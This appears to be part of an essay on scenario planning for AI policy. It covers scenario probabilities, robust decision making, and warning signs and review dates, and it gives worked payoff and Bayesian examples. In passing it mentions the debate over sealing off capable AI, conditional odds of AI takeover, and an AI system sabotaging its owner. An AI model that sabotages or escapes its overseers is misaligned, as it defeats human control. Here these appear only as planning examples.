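Detailed stories about AI are more often set at early dates than at late ones. There are good arguments for giving early dates some extra weight, but early dates also make more exciting stories, and there is no reason to expect the attention a story gets for being exciting to match the attention it deserves. Funders who accept the arguments should still work out how much extra weight the arguments justify, and check whether existing work already gives early dates more than that.

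Focusing on one scenario can also leave people unprepared for a more ordinary one. For years, people who worried about AI argued over whether a very capable system could be sealed off from the outside world. Some of them gave little thought to what would happen if developers didn't try, and they were surprised when OpenAI was founded in December 2015 with a public commitment to openness. Today companies routinely give their systems access to the internet. The old debate still had some use, since evaluators need secure test environments, but it addressed a narrower problem than the one that arose.

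A funder can respond by paying for one good scenario that few people find exciting, such as one in which AI improves slowly until 2040 and governments change several times. The Centre for Future Generations did something similar by including a plateau in its set of scenarios. Adding dozens more would be unwise, partly because few people would read them and partly because Tetlock's experts became less accurate as they imagined more possibilities.

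### Should scenarios come with probabilities?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, published 40 emissions scenarios without saying how likely any of them was. In 2001, Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, objected in *Nature* that policymakers need probabilities to judge risks. If experts did not supply them, he argued, users would make up their own, perhaps by treating every scenario as equally likely.

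Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that probability in the natural sciences rests on repeated measurements. Nobody can rerun the twenty-first century to see how often people choose coal. Emissions depend on decisions that people haven't made yet, and assigning probabilities might give the false impression that scientists knew what those decisions would be.

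The later history of RCP8.5 mostly supports Schneider, because users did invent a likelihood for it by calling it "business as usual". But Grübler and Nakicenovic had identified a real difficulty, because a scenario can influence the choices that decide whether it happens. If governments regulate AI in response to a frightening scenario, that scenario becomes less likely, and its original probability may look wrong even if it was right when published.

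Analysts can partly solve this by tying each probability to a stated policy. An analyst could give an AI takeover a 30% chance if governments pass no new laws and 15% if they require outside inspections, and leave others to estimate which will happen. These figures still depend on judgement, and another expert might say 5% and 4%. Publishing several experts' estimates side by side is better than publishing one precise-looking average, because it shows how much they disagree.

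Stating probabilities does little by itself to correct over-reliance on a scenario. The forecasters in Istanbul gave probabilities, but the story had already distorted them. *AI 2027* gave probabilities too, and many readers remembered only the title. Probabilities help most when people estimate them before writing the story, keep them next to its main claims, and use them in a decision.

### Testing a policy in thousands of futures

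Planners can sometimes avoid the argument about probabilities by looking for a policy that does reasonably well across all the plausible ones. Suppose a government can prepare for slow AI progress, prepare for fast progress, or start with a small programme and expand it if progress turns out to be fast. With invented payoffs:

| Policy | Payoff if progress is slow | Payoff if progress is fast |
|---|---|---|
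| Prepare for slow progress | 10 | 0 |
| Prepare for fast progress | 4 | 10 |
| Start small and expand | 8 | 7 |

If p is the probability of fast progress, the expected payoffs are 10 − 10p, 4 + 6p and 8 − p. Starting small is the best policy whenever p is between about 22% and 57%. Two advisers who estimate p at 25% and 55% can therefore recommend the same policy.

Analysts at the RAND Corporation developed a method called robust decision making, which extends this idea to problems with many uncertain quantities. They test a proposed policy by running a computer model of the problem thousands of times with different assumptions about, for example, how fast AI improves, how many companies lead the field and how quickly workers find new jobs. An algorithm searches the results for combinations of assumptions under which the policy tends to fail. The analysts then change the policy to deal with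 those cases and run the model again.

Suppose a plan to support displaced workers fails in 1,500 of 10,000 simulated futures. The search finds 1,200 futures that combine rapid job losses with falling tax revenue. The plan fails in 1,020 of these, which is 85% of the futures with this combination and 68% of all failures. The government now has a specific weakness to fix, perhaps by arranging emergency borrowing in advance. It also has a scenario that deserves a detailed write-up, chosen for its effect on the plan rather than because someone thought of a good story.

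The 15% failure rate depends on the assumptions the analysts put into the model, so it is not the plan's chance of failing in the real world. If they had included more cases of rapid job loss, the plan would have failed more often in the model, even with no change in the real world.

Another weakness of robust decision making is that thousands of runs of one model can share the same error. If AI can only replace workers in the model, no run will produce a future in which an AI system sabotages its owner. The method is better suited to physical systems such as rivers and reservoirs, because engineers know roughly how water behaves, while nobody has equations that good for relations between Washington and Beijing. It seems to be rare in AI policy, and would probably be most useful at first for narrow questions about budgets, staffing or the supply of chips. People would still have to write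 stories to find out what the model had left out.

### Warning signs and review dates

Starting small works only if the government recognises fast progress in time to expand its programme. Suppose the warning comes late, so that the payoff in a fast future is 2 instead of 7. The expected payoff of starting small then falls to 8 − 6p, and it is no longer the best of the three policies for any value of p. A planner who recommends flexibility therefore needs to say what the government will watch for and how long it will have to react.

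A good warning sign appears early and rarely appears by mistake, and there is usually some conflict between the two. Suppose fast progress has a 10% chance. A particular sign, such as a company claiming that AI now does most of its research, would appear in 80% of fast futures and 20% of slow ones. If it appears, the probability of fast progress rises to:

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) ≈ 31%

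This is high enough to justify hiring staff and drafting emergency laws, but probably not high enough to justify shutting down data centres. A government could take cheap measures in response to early, unreliable signs and reserve expensive measures for later, more reliable ones. It should write down in advance which signs will trigger which measures, because officials who have grown attached to a scenario can easily interpret almost any news as confirmation.

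Some of the most informative signs are hidden. A company may not want its rivals to know how much of its research AI can do, and a government may classify what its spies have learned. If outsiders expect to see a sign only when it is nearly too late to act, they have to prepare before they see it or persuade companies to report sooner.

A review date is useful even when no warning sign appears. The AI Futures Project took about seven months to add its note explaining that 2027 had never been its median, and the "business as usual" label for RCP8.5 lasted much longer. If the scientists who published RCP8.5 had promised to check its assumptions about coal every three years, researchers would at least have had an up-to-date judgement to cite. An AI scenario needs more frequent reviews, perhaps every six months, because a forecast about next year's models can soon be checked against what happened.

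Reviews can also do harm. If a funder reconsiders a five-year programme after every new model, the staff will spend much of their time defending it and may leave for more secure jobs. The funder can avoid this by deciding at the start what result would justify a change, using the threshold for acting from the decision test. If a programme is worthwhile when the scenario's probability is above 5%, a fall from 20% to 12% is no reason to close it, but a fall to 2% is.
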